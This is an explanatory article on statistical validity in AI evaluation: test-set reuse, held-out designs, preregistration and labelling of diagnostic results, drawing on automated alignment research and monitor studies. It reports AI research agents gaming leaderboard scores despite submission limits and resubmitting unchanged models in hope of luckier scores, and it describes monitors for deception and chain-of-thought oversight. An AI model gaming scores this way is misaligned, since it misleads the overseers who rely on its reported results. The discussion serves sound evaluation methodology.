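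Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the agents from gaming the scores only when the limits were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and gamed the scores anyway. The agents also raised scores in other ways that the researchers had not predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Its examples are shortcuts on mathematics and code tasks, so it is unclear whether the disqualifications covered seed selection.

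Luck alone probably doesn't explain most of the lead over the human result. If the gap between teacher and fully supervised student were 20 points, as in the example above, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 would be about 15 points of accuracy. Picking the best of 100 equally good variants on 1,000 items would add only about 2.5 points, though agents that learn from each score can inflate the result further. The ranking of the agents' own methods is much less certain, because another method reached 0.93, less than a point of accuracy behind the winner under the same assumption.

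A second set of chat comparisons from the same sources, scored once after the search, would have shown how much of the 0.97 came from reusing the test set. Other projects have tested their results this way. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), an agent developed methods for reconstructing medical scans, and its methods were scored on the test set only once, after the search ended. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used recordings of Quran recitation, the experimenters fixed three hypotheses beforehand and scored each final solution themselves on an untouched split.

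### From chat to mathematics, code and production

Wen and colleagues did test some of the methods on other data:

| Test | What was new | Result | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | Nothing, since the agents had optimised this score | PGR 0.97 | The search can raise this score |
| Mathematics, best method | Task and data | PGR 0.94 | The method works on another task |
| Code, best method | Task and data | PGR 0.47 | The method works on another task |
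| Production trial, another method | Method, model, data and training system | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise | That method helps a large commercial model |

The mathematics result is the best evidence that the winning method has real value, because lucky choices on chat items cannot directly inflate a mathematics score. The researchers kept the method's components fixed but allowed its numerical settings to be retuned, which may have slightly inflated the mathematics and code scores. Both tests used the same two models as the search, so they don't show whether the method works with other models.

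On code, the best method still recovered about twice as much of the gap as the best human-tuned method. Its PGR fell from 0.97 on chat, which could mean that the chat score was inflated, that the method suits code less well, or both. Harder items are less likely to explain this drop than they would be to explain a drop in accuracy, because PGR compares the student with two other models on the same items.

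A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues point out that the method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much weaker on code. If that is the cause, the failure shows a limit on where the method can be used, but it is little evidence about whether the method's chat score was due to luck.

Le and colleagues show how a reference model can help explain a drop in performance. They trained student models to predict people's preferences on one dataset, then tested them on others. On the new datasets, students trained on weak labels fell an average of 6.4 points short of the fully supervised ceiling. Their figures imply that students trained on correct labels from the original dataset would still have fallen about 5.2 points short, so most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset. These numbers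 don't apply directly to the study by Wen and colleagues, who retrained their methods for each task instead of applying an already trained model to new tasks.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses the same kind of control. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more on hidden cases than the scores of the best-known designs. About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases. A developer who looked only at the raw drop might have attributed all of it to overfitting.

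The production trial, which used Claude Sonnet 4, is the easiest result to misread. According to the summary, it tested the agents' "most effective" method, but the method identified in the technical account had scored 0.78 on chat, so it wasn't the one that scored 0.97. The tested method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's preferences, and trains on corrected labels. The trial's gain of 0.5 is in percentage points, so it can't be compared with a PGR of 0.47.

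Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the large model's knowledge. They prompted it to choose between two answers by giving a single letter, without reasoning first, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Their explanation is plausible but untested. A gain within noise doesn't show that the method is useless. For example, with 1,000 items and 20% disagreement, a paired test would reliably detect only gains of about 4 points or more.

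### A design with a separate final test

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used a stricter design on a different problem. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

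The design gave each evaluation a different job:

- **Search benchmarks.** The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. For each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.
- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents never saw this one. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods.
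- **An audit.** An AI auditor, using a tool called Petri, invented new conversations to provoke the failure, and a judge model graded the worst behaviour. The researchers used the audit only to test the chosen method.

Chen and colleagues state that the held-out benchmark is a validation set for that choice and that the audit is the test. This separation fixes the main weakness of the April study, which used one score for all three purposes. The agents also had to submit trained models instead of predictions, which made the test answers harder to exploit.

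For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This method was picked by search score alone, so the later selection did not affect its held-out result. The chosen methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained models in almost all the audits. This is good evidence that the methods reduce these failures compared with doing nothing. Some held-out benchmarks differed more from the search benchmarks than others. For power seeking, the new items were other games from the same collection, while for prompt injection they involved an agent using tools.

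There is less evidence that the winner is better than the other methods the agents found. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, with 100 conversations each. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
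| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method in the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the improvement. On deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than the middle one, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 points safer to 1.1 points less safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, or that steady gains look flat on this scale. The winner's curse could also produce this pattern.

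The breadth of the search benchmarks also mattered. One team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its winning method closed 71% of the gap there even after the researchers retrained the model, so a lucky training run can't explain the result. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%, respectively. The gain was apparently specific to the benchmark the agents had optimised.

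The check for side effects was weak. It rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 instruction-following prompts, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With a paired test, any drop above about 7.5 points would have been significant if the two models disagreed on 30% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues accept that their check can rule out a collapse in abilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

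Some selection of lucky scores also continued. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. The researchers excluded the flagged attempts, and none became a reported method. This removes deliberate reruns, but picking the best of many honest attempts still favors lucky scores.

### The comparison with human researchers

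Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea, and the team tested each proposal by training models with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents' score came from the best of roughly 150 methods, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upwards. The agents could also learn from each result, whereas the researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas might have worked after an adjustment or two.

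The headline numbers for deception overstate the difference between the agents' methods and the human proposals. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while human proposals closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of only the best method from each run, and the 20% is an average of all the human proposals. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Scoring both sides on the held-out benchmark and in the audits would have been fairer, because neither had optimised for those. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

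In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 optimised the audit score directly, so the audit was no longer a separate test, and the 65% may be somewhat too high.

Even a sound final test needs a failure that researchers know how to measure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research lacks clear criteria for success and that people often misjudge it in systematic ways. Training agents to win human approval would then leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The August study avoids much of this problem by choosing failures that already have benchmarks. Its first version was titled *Automated Researchers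 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

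## Keeping a held-out set valid

A set is no longer held-out once its scores shape the tool, as happened with the agents in the April study. Most teams reuse their test sets far less, but every score they see can affect what they try next. This adaptive reuse can undermine a set's validity much more than picking the best tool from a fixed list.

### How scores leak information

Suppose a team cannot see the labels of 60 test transcripts but can submit verdicts and see the exact score. If it changes its verdict on one transcript and the number correct rises from 45 to 46, it knows the right answer for that transcript. Changing each verdict in turn would reveal all 60 labels. Few developers would do this deliberately, but a developer who keeps each small change that raises the score learns about the labels in a similar way.

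Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an efficient way to exploit such scores when each item has one of two labels:

1. Submit k sets of random guesses and note each score.
2. Discard the sets that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the remaining sets.
4. Submit the result.

The vote has a true accuracy of 50%, because nobody has looked at the items. On the test set, though, each remaining set of guesses is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table compares the vote's expected score with the highest score among the random sets themselves:

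| Sets of guesses | Test items | Highest single score | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 66% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 71% | 99% |
| 100 | 300 | 57% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 59% | 84% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 52% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 53% | 61% |

For k submissions fixed in advance, the worst-case error on a held-out set of n items grows roughly with √((log k)/n). The vote, which is the final submission, is the only one that depends on earlier scores, and its error grows roughly with √(k/n). One adaptive step is therefore enough to cause the faster growth. Making ten times as many guesses raises the error for the fixed submissions by less than a third but roughly triples the vote's error, unless the vote's score is already close to 100%.

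Analysts can make the same mistake by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 held-out items and 10,000 measurements of each item, all pure noise. The analyst kept only measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, which looks like good practice, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

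Developers who reuse a test set usually overfit to it less than these cases suggest. The analysis of 120 Kaggle competitions found little overfitting, although Dwork, Feldman and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of it in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that analysts learn little about the test set if they use it only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explores a related explanation, that a strategy with a short description cannot contain much information about the test set. Its experiments used AI research agents on eight datasets, and the same agents could be made to overfit by giving them access to the validation data.

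### The reusable holdout

The standard solution is to collect fresh items for every new test, but ten tests then need ten times as many items as one. Dwork and colleagues looked for a solution that needs fewer items, and turned to differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one item in the data barely changes the probability of any output. Developers who see only the outputs of such an algorithm learn very little about individual items, so they cannot fit a tool to those items.

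Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer uses a training set freely, but only the algorithm can read the held-out set.
2. For each version of the tool, the algorithm compares the scores on the two sets.
3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score.
4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
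5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A developer whose versions do not overfit learns almost nothing about the held-out set and can keep asking questions about it. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. In the simulation, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the false 63% result.

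A set of a few hundred items is too small for the guarantee. With the constants in the proof, answering ten questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about a million items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation used looser settings, but these would not help much on 300 items. The standard error of a 75% score on a set that size is 2.5 points, so chance alone would push the gap past a 4-point threshold more than one time in ten and use up the budget.

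### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where people mainly need to know the best score so far. When a new submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

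With a step of 5 points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions a developer makes. This limits the number of possible score histories, so the proof can treat all the submissions a developer might make under any of them as one fixed list. With k submissions and n items, the error is at most about the cube root of (log kn)/n.

For ten submissions to a set of 300 items, this theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 45 points, which is too weak to be useful. If the ten submissions are fixed in advance, the bound is 10 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows with the cube of the desired precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many items. The number needed also grows with the number of accounts, which would matter for a group of AI agents with one account each. *Climbing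 a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents an attack that seriously biases the original Ladder and proposes a version with added noise. With n items, the new version's error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), which is still too slow to help much on small sets.

A more practical version of the Ladder publishes a new score when the gain in a paired comparison exceeds one standard error, rather than a fixed step. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and only a few positions in the top ten changed. In the running example, the best prompt's 10-point gain exceeds its standard error of 5.6 points, so this Ladder would publish the new score. But a single useless prompt has about a 16% chance of passing the same threshold. The Ladder limits how much a long series of submissions can leak about the held-out set, but it doesn't show that a particular winner is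 better.

### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok propose revealing even less in *The Generic Holdout* (2018). A researcher explores one part of the data freely, proposes a hypothesis, and learns only whether it passed a test on the other part, not the p-value or the effect size. The researcher can then explore further and try again, stopping once a set number of hypotheses have passed.

If the researcher stops at the first pass, every earlier test must have failed. Someone could therefore in principle have written the whole list of hypotheses in advance by assuming that each one would fail, so the ordinary correction for a fixed list applies. More generally, with up to s attempts, k passes and a significance threshold of p for each test, the chance of any false discovery is at most s^k × p.

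This is the most useful of the three designs for sets of several hundred items. Suppose the monitor team allows itself eight attempts and stops at the first pass. Each test must use a threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes about 1,010 transcripts, instead of the 620 needed for a single attempt, but the team can reuse them for all eight attempts. Eight single-use tests would take 4,960. Allowing twenty attempts would raise the requirement only to about 1,180.

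The design works only if nobody on the team sees the hidden numbers, so someone outside the team should run the tests. It also doesn't give a fair estimate of the gain, so Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend using another held-out set to estimate it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to self-improving agents that reuse a benchmark. The agents learn only whether each change was accepted, and the method divides the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions.

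### A procedure for a single test

A team with one version to test can avoid this machinery by using its held-out items once:

1. Divide the items by source, so that transcripts from the same project, conversation or template stay together.
2. Diagnose and tune on one part, and leave the other unread.
3. Freeze the new version, the version it must beat, the metric, the smallest worthwhile gain and the rules for excluding items.
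4. Calculate how many items are needed to detect that gain.
5. Run both versions once on all the held-out items.
6. Keep every failure, including crashes and unreadable answers, unless a rule from step 3 excludes it.
7. Report the result, then move the items to the diagnostic set.

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure for a system that diagnoses bad answers from a supercomputing centre's support assistant. They described an early test on 97 answers as developmental because those answers had shaped the system. For the formal test, they split 150 new expert-labelled answers by session, with 98 for development and 52 for evaluation. Splitting by session keeps each conversation in one set, but the most common opening question appeared in 33 sessions, so near-duplicates could still end up in both.

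Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. Because results can change this much without a meaningful change to the prompt, a team should rerun the old version alongside the new one.

On the 52 evaluation answers, correct diagnoses rose from 35 to 40. Even if the new version corrected five diagnoses and introduced no new errors, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, so an improvement of that size could not have been significant on this set. Jiang and colleagues state that they did not use the evaluation answers to choose changes, but they also report reverting one revision when agreement on the evaluation split fell from 72% to 66%. Using held-out items to make such decisions turns them into development items.

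*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes even smaller held-out sets for self-improving agents. On its largest suite, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is a net two cases and could easily be luck, though the paper defends the result as evidence of generalization. The paper is more cautious about its other held-out sets, which have four to eight cases, and recommends having no held-out set for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

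Freezing the test in advance does not help if the metric is poor. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested a system for writing social media posts. They used 44 earlier tasks only for diagnosis, locked a new set of 96, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file so that anyone could detect later changes. They kept failures in the analysis and ruled out using the set, once revealed, to confirm a later version. None of their four planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. When people checked a subset, only one of the four effects had the same direction as in the judge model's scores, and the first two reviewers agreed no more often than chance would predict.

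### Interim looks and preregistration

Teams often want to check the results before a test is finished. If the new prompt is no better and the team tests at the 5% level after 310 transcripts and again after 620, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced checks, it is about 14%.

The team can take interim looks at the results if it plans them and uses stricter thresholds. One standard plan for two looks sets the p-value threshold at about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end. The team would stop early only for a gain of about 7 points or more, and the total number of transcripts would hardly change. If the test stops early, the estimated gain will tend to be too high, as with any significant result from a small sample.

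An interim look is safer if it checks only how often the prompts disagree, without revealing which performs better. If the disagreement rate is 30% instead of 20%, the team needs about 930 transcripts and can extend the test if the plan allows.

Preregistration makes such plans public before data collection begins. Vaccaro's (2026) *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents. Researchers record the exact model version, settings and prompts, the main outcome and statistical test, and how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. They may change the design partway through if they wrote down the decision rules beforehand. They can also run any other analyses they like, provided they label them as exploratory.

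Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates shift towards a number mentioned earlier, as people's do. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from an effect in the opposite direction to one stronger than is typical in people. A researcher who reported only a few combinations could have reached almost any conclusion.

Researchers using the template also report their pilot history, including how many prompts they tried. The monitor team would disclose its eight prompts and the 60 transcripts it tested them on. This history does not bias a new test on fresh transcripts, but it helps readers decide how much weight to give the earlier 10-point gain. Disclosing any previous confirmatory tests is more important, because a team that runs five and reports only the best is again doing best-of-K reporting.

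Vaccaro seems right that low costs make unreported searching easier, a reply to some researchers who have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A more serious objection is that a team can run the experiment privately and register it afterwards. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but this relies on their honesty. Protection is stronger when an outside party holds the labels, as Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest journals could do.

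### The confirmatory test in the running example

The monitor team freezes the prompt that scored 51 out of 60 and sets aside the other seven. It will compare this prompt with version 1 on 620 new transcripts, using accuracy as the main metric and 5 points as the smallest worthwhile gain. Unreadable verdicts will count as errors. The team also decides in advance how much of a rise in missed misbehaviour it will accept.

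Suppose the prompts disagree on 124 of the new transcripts, or 20%. The result could then fall anywhere in this range:

| Only the new prompt right | Only version 1 right | Gain in points (95% interval) | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 9.0 (5.6 to 12.5) | Better, by more than 5 points |
| 74 | 50 | 3.9 (0.4 to 7.4) | Better, but perhaps by less than 5 points |
| 68 | 56 | 1.9 (−1.6 to 5.5) | Inconclusive |
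| 60 | 64 | −0.6 (−4.2 to 2.9) | Not better by 5 points |
| 48 | 76 | −4.5 (−8.0 to −1.0) | Worse |

A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain, and about the same chance of ruling one out if the prompts are equally accurate.

In the second case, the team can claim an improvement, but not a 5-point improvement. Whether to switch then depends on cost and on whether the new prompt stayed within the limit for missed misbehaviour. In the inconclusive case, the team should not add transcripts until the result becomes significant, because that would be a series of unplanned looks at the data. It can keep version 1 or plan a new test with fresh transcripts. It should also not pool the new results with those from the original 60, because that would bring back some of the bias from choosing among eight prompts.

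Afterwards, the team can open all 620 transcripts and study the errors, but the next prompt will need its own held-out set.

### What a held-out set costs

If an expert needs an hour to label each transcript, the test needs 620 hours of labelling. If the transcripts come in groups of ten, each from a single project, it could need nearly twice that. The team also cannot learn from these transcripts until the test is over, so it may miss failures it could have fixed. A team with only 100 labelled transcripts may do better to use them all for diagnosis and make no claim of improvement, since holding out 20 would provide very little evidence for one.

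Held-out sets also become outdated, even if nobody opens them. A set of transcripts from spring measures how well a monitor handles the agents that were running then. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tests for a related problem by tuning agents on one set of tasks and then introducing another. One automatic optimizer, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set that did not carry over well to the second.

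The mix of items can also differ from real use. Jiang and colleagues deliberately balanced their labelled sample across types of cases, and they warn that accuracy measured on it does not apply to all 2,174 answers they analysed. A team can reduce both problems by labelling a random sample of new transcripts each month, keeping the newest unread for the next test and moving older ones to the diagnostic set. At 100 transcripts a month, though, collecting a test set of 620 would take more than six months, and by then the oldest transcripts might no longer resemble the monitor's current inputs.

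## Labelling a report as diagnostic

A team that cannot run a powered held-out test may still want to publish its diagnostic results, because other teams can learn from the failures it found. But readers may mistake the best score for proof of improvement. A label next to the score can make that mistake less likely if it gives the score's history and lists the conclusions the score supports.

### What reports disclose now

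Readers can rarely find out how a published score was obtained. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results and checks what information accompanies them. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 96.5% of these combinations, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.

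Developers and outside evaluators had both reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%. This comparison ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of the gaps.

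The median benchmark had about a tenth of its documentation fields filled, and the field for a preregistration link was always empty. A reader who starts from a score therefore has no link to a preregistered plan. Some evaluations may still have been preregistered, since the system takes its data from existing databases and leaderboards, which may have no place for such a link.

Even a complete record of settings would not show that a team had tried alternatives. Someone who knew the temperature and answer length could rerun the monitor team's best prompt, but would not learn that seven other prompts had done worse. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pilot runs and similar decisions to linked preregistrations, and none of the records had one.

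*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), another proposal with almost the same name, describes a short summary sheet for each model. The sheet lists the languages and types of input tested, and the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score. The sample card for a small model, OLMo-2-7B, gives nine capability scores to one decimal place. It has no column for the number of items or the margin of error, and no field for preregistration. A developer could complete the card for the best of eight variants without mentioning the others.

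*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) goes further on both points. It is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Under the standard, a report should give the number of items, the uncertainty and the number of runs. It should also describe which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer preregistered those conditions. A developer that did not preregister them can apparently meet the last requirement by saying so. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, so readers still have to judge the quality of the test.

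McCaslin and colleagues accept either a mean or a maximum as a representative score, and that part of the standard would need changing for oversight tools. Reporting the highest of several runs is cautious when the concern is what a model might be capable of, but it makes a monitor look stronger than it is.

Official guidance on measurement is also recent. NAAIMES explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of its July 2026 guide, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft with a part on analysing and reporting results. NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026, took comments until March 31, and intends the practices to be voluntary. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a public comment on the draft, lists the first two practices as defining an evaluation's objectives and choosing benchmarks that meet them. A label that begins with the purpose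 of the test would give readers the objective defined under the first practice.

### Evidence about a product and about a process

A label also has to name what the claim is about. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, make this point about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is supposed to become better at improving itself. They distinguish the product claim that the final system beats the initial one from process claims about the method that produced the final system, such as that the gains would recur if someone ran the method again, or that the system has become a better improver.

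They searched a preprint server for papers that used the phrase, up to October 17, 2026, and found 114 eligible studies. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. The 90 studies reported the following:

| Evidence | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks, even if only partly separate | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
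| Uncertainty for the main results | 51% |
| Two or more reruns of the whole process, each with a separate evaluation | 22% |
| A control run with random or missing feedback | 19% |

The 60% is probably too high. A language model did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. When the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the self-described studies in that sample, only 45% evaluated on tasks not used in selection, and 14% evaluated at least two reruns.

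The missing reruns matter because a single winning result may be largely due to luck. Athanor, one study in the collection, re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates with new random seeds. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as the winner's curse would produce.

To show that one improver is better than another, a study has to start both from the same system with the same budget. Suppose any improver gains 0.1 when it starts from system A and 0.8 when it starts from system B. If a team observes its old improver on A and its new one on B, the new one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four gave both improvers the same starting system and budget. One of the four, MetaRSI, made two copies of a system and gave one to each improver. The original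 improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

The same distinction applies to the monitor team. Testing its chosen prompt on 620 new transcripts could support a product claim about that prompt, but it would not show that writing eight prompts and keeping the highest scorer is a good way to improve monitors. To show that, the team would have to repeat the whole search several times, preferably with different diagnostic transcripts, and test each winning prompt on held-out transcripts.

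Chen, Zhu and Zheng also show why a label should identify the grader. In a self-play experiment they describe, a model's own judge passed 72% of its outputs at first and 94% later, while the share of exactly correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. New items graded by a judge with the same weakness would not have exposed this problem.

### Levels of claim

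A label limits use only if it rules something out. Gao attaches each monitor result to one of three levels of claim and fixes the evidence for each level in advance:

| Level | What a developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Representation accessibility | The model's activations contain information about the event | A probe, fixed during development, that ranks held-out cases well |
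| Restricted predictive value | Activations improve on a specified text monitor | A clear gain over a capable monitor that reads the same material up to the same moment |
| Alarm-policy validity | The monitor works as an alarm | A threshold set on separate data, false alarms within the limit, enough detections, and a minimum number of test cases fixed in advance |

A program checks the levels in order and stops at the first one whose evidence is incomplete, so missing evidence has the same effect as a failed test. A developer who never compared a probe with a text monitor cannot claim the second level by arguing that the probe would have performed better. The program only reads results that the developer has frozen, and it cannot fit a model or search for a better threshold.

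The audit described earlier found that no monitor reached the third level. On Models Under Pressure and LASR, monitors reached only the second. Activations clearly helped on those benchmarks, but the monitors detected too few cases. Gao also had not set a minimum number of test cases before looking at the benchmarks, and this can't be done retroactively. On AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, monitors reached only the first level because activations did not clearly improve on the text monitor.

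AgentDojo also received the mark "support-insufficient" because its test contained 38 bad cases and the plan required 40. The two missing cases made almost no statistical difference. At a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 12.7 percentage points with 38 cases and 12.4 with 40. The minimum of 40 was a planning choice rather than a mathematical requirement.

The minimum is still worth enforcing. If 38 cases are accepted as close enough this time, someone will argue for 36 next time, probably when the result is attractive. Running extra cases to make up the shortfall would have been no better, because a researcher who has seen the scores can add data only when it suits them. The diagnostic label did not change what the test found, and Gao reports that the main conclusions hold regardless of the shortfall.

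The order of the levels suits researchers studying activations better than it suits operators. A probe that worked well as an alarm but only matched the text monitor would never get past the first level, even if it cost a hundredth as much to run. Someone who wants a reliable alarm can reasonably skip the comparison and go straight to the third level's requirements.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label that doesn't rank claims. It applies to claims about a model's written reasoning, which people might use to understand how the model reached an answer or to catch bad behaviour. Researchers break their study's claim into the links it depends on and mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. The study licenses the conclusion if the evidence supports every link, and licenses it conditionally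 if at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported. If any link is unsupported, the study does not license the conclusion.

Their worked example concerns a tutoring assistant that sometimes gives a wrong answer because the prompt claims that an expert endorses it. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the claim had swayed the answer. They therefore approve using the monitor to flag swayed answers "on cases like these", but not showing students the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer, because their experiments did not establish that the two are linked.

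This format makes it easy to see which conclusions readers should not draw, but "supported" can cover very different amounts of evidence. Only 11 of the 22 cases were swayed answers. The monitor caught all 11, but even if they were a random sample, this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 24% of such cases. Li and colleagues also found that a simple rule using only the final answer did just as well, so the test does not show that the monitor needed the reasoning. A reader who saw only the tick mark would miss both facts, so the counts should appear beside it.

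### Which propositions a test supports

Evaluators can work out much of a label before running the test. Kaur makes this argument for red-team evaluations, in reply to critics who had come close to calling safety benchmarks worthless. Kaur argues that such a benchmark can be strong evidence for one proposition and almost no evidence for another, and that evaluators can use simple arithmetic to tell which is which.

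Suppose an unacceptable model produces a harmful output on a share p of prompts and an acceptable model does so half as often. After n independent prompts without a harmful output, the odds that the model is unacceptable change by a factor of:

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

For AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and a harm rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.07. A clean run makes the odds of an acceptable model almost 14 times as high. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, the same clean run improves the odds by less than 3%. The table gives the number of prompts, all without a harmful output, that different conclusions require:

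| Conclusion from a clean test | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an acceptable model double | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unacceptable model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds rise tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds rise a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row a laboratory needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If deploying an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model seemed equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable at first, the odds that it is acceptable have to rise a hundredfold. These figures depend on assumed harm rates, which Kaur acknowledges are poorly known for current models, and on the choice to call half the rate acceptable.

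A good score is also not enough to show an improvement. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 clean prompts are enough for the second row of the table. Showing that one model produces harmful outputs half as often as another takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, with 80% power in a one-sided test on separate samples. A test can therefore support a statement about a tool's error rate and still be much too small to compare the tool with its predecessor. A label that only graded the evidence as strong or weak would not show this difference.

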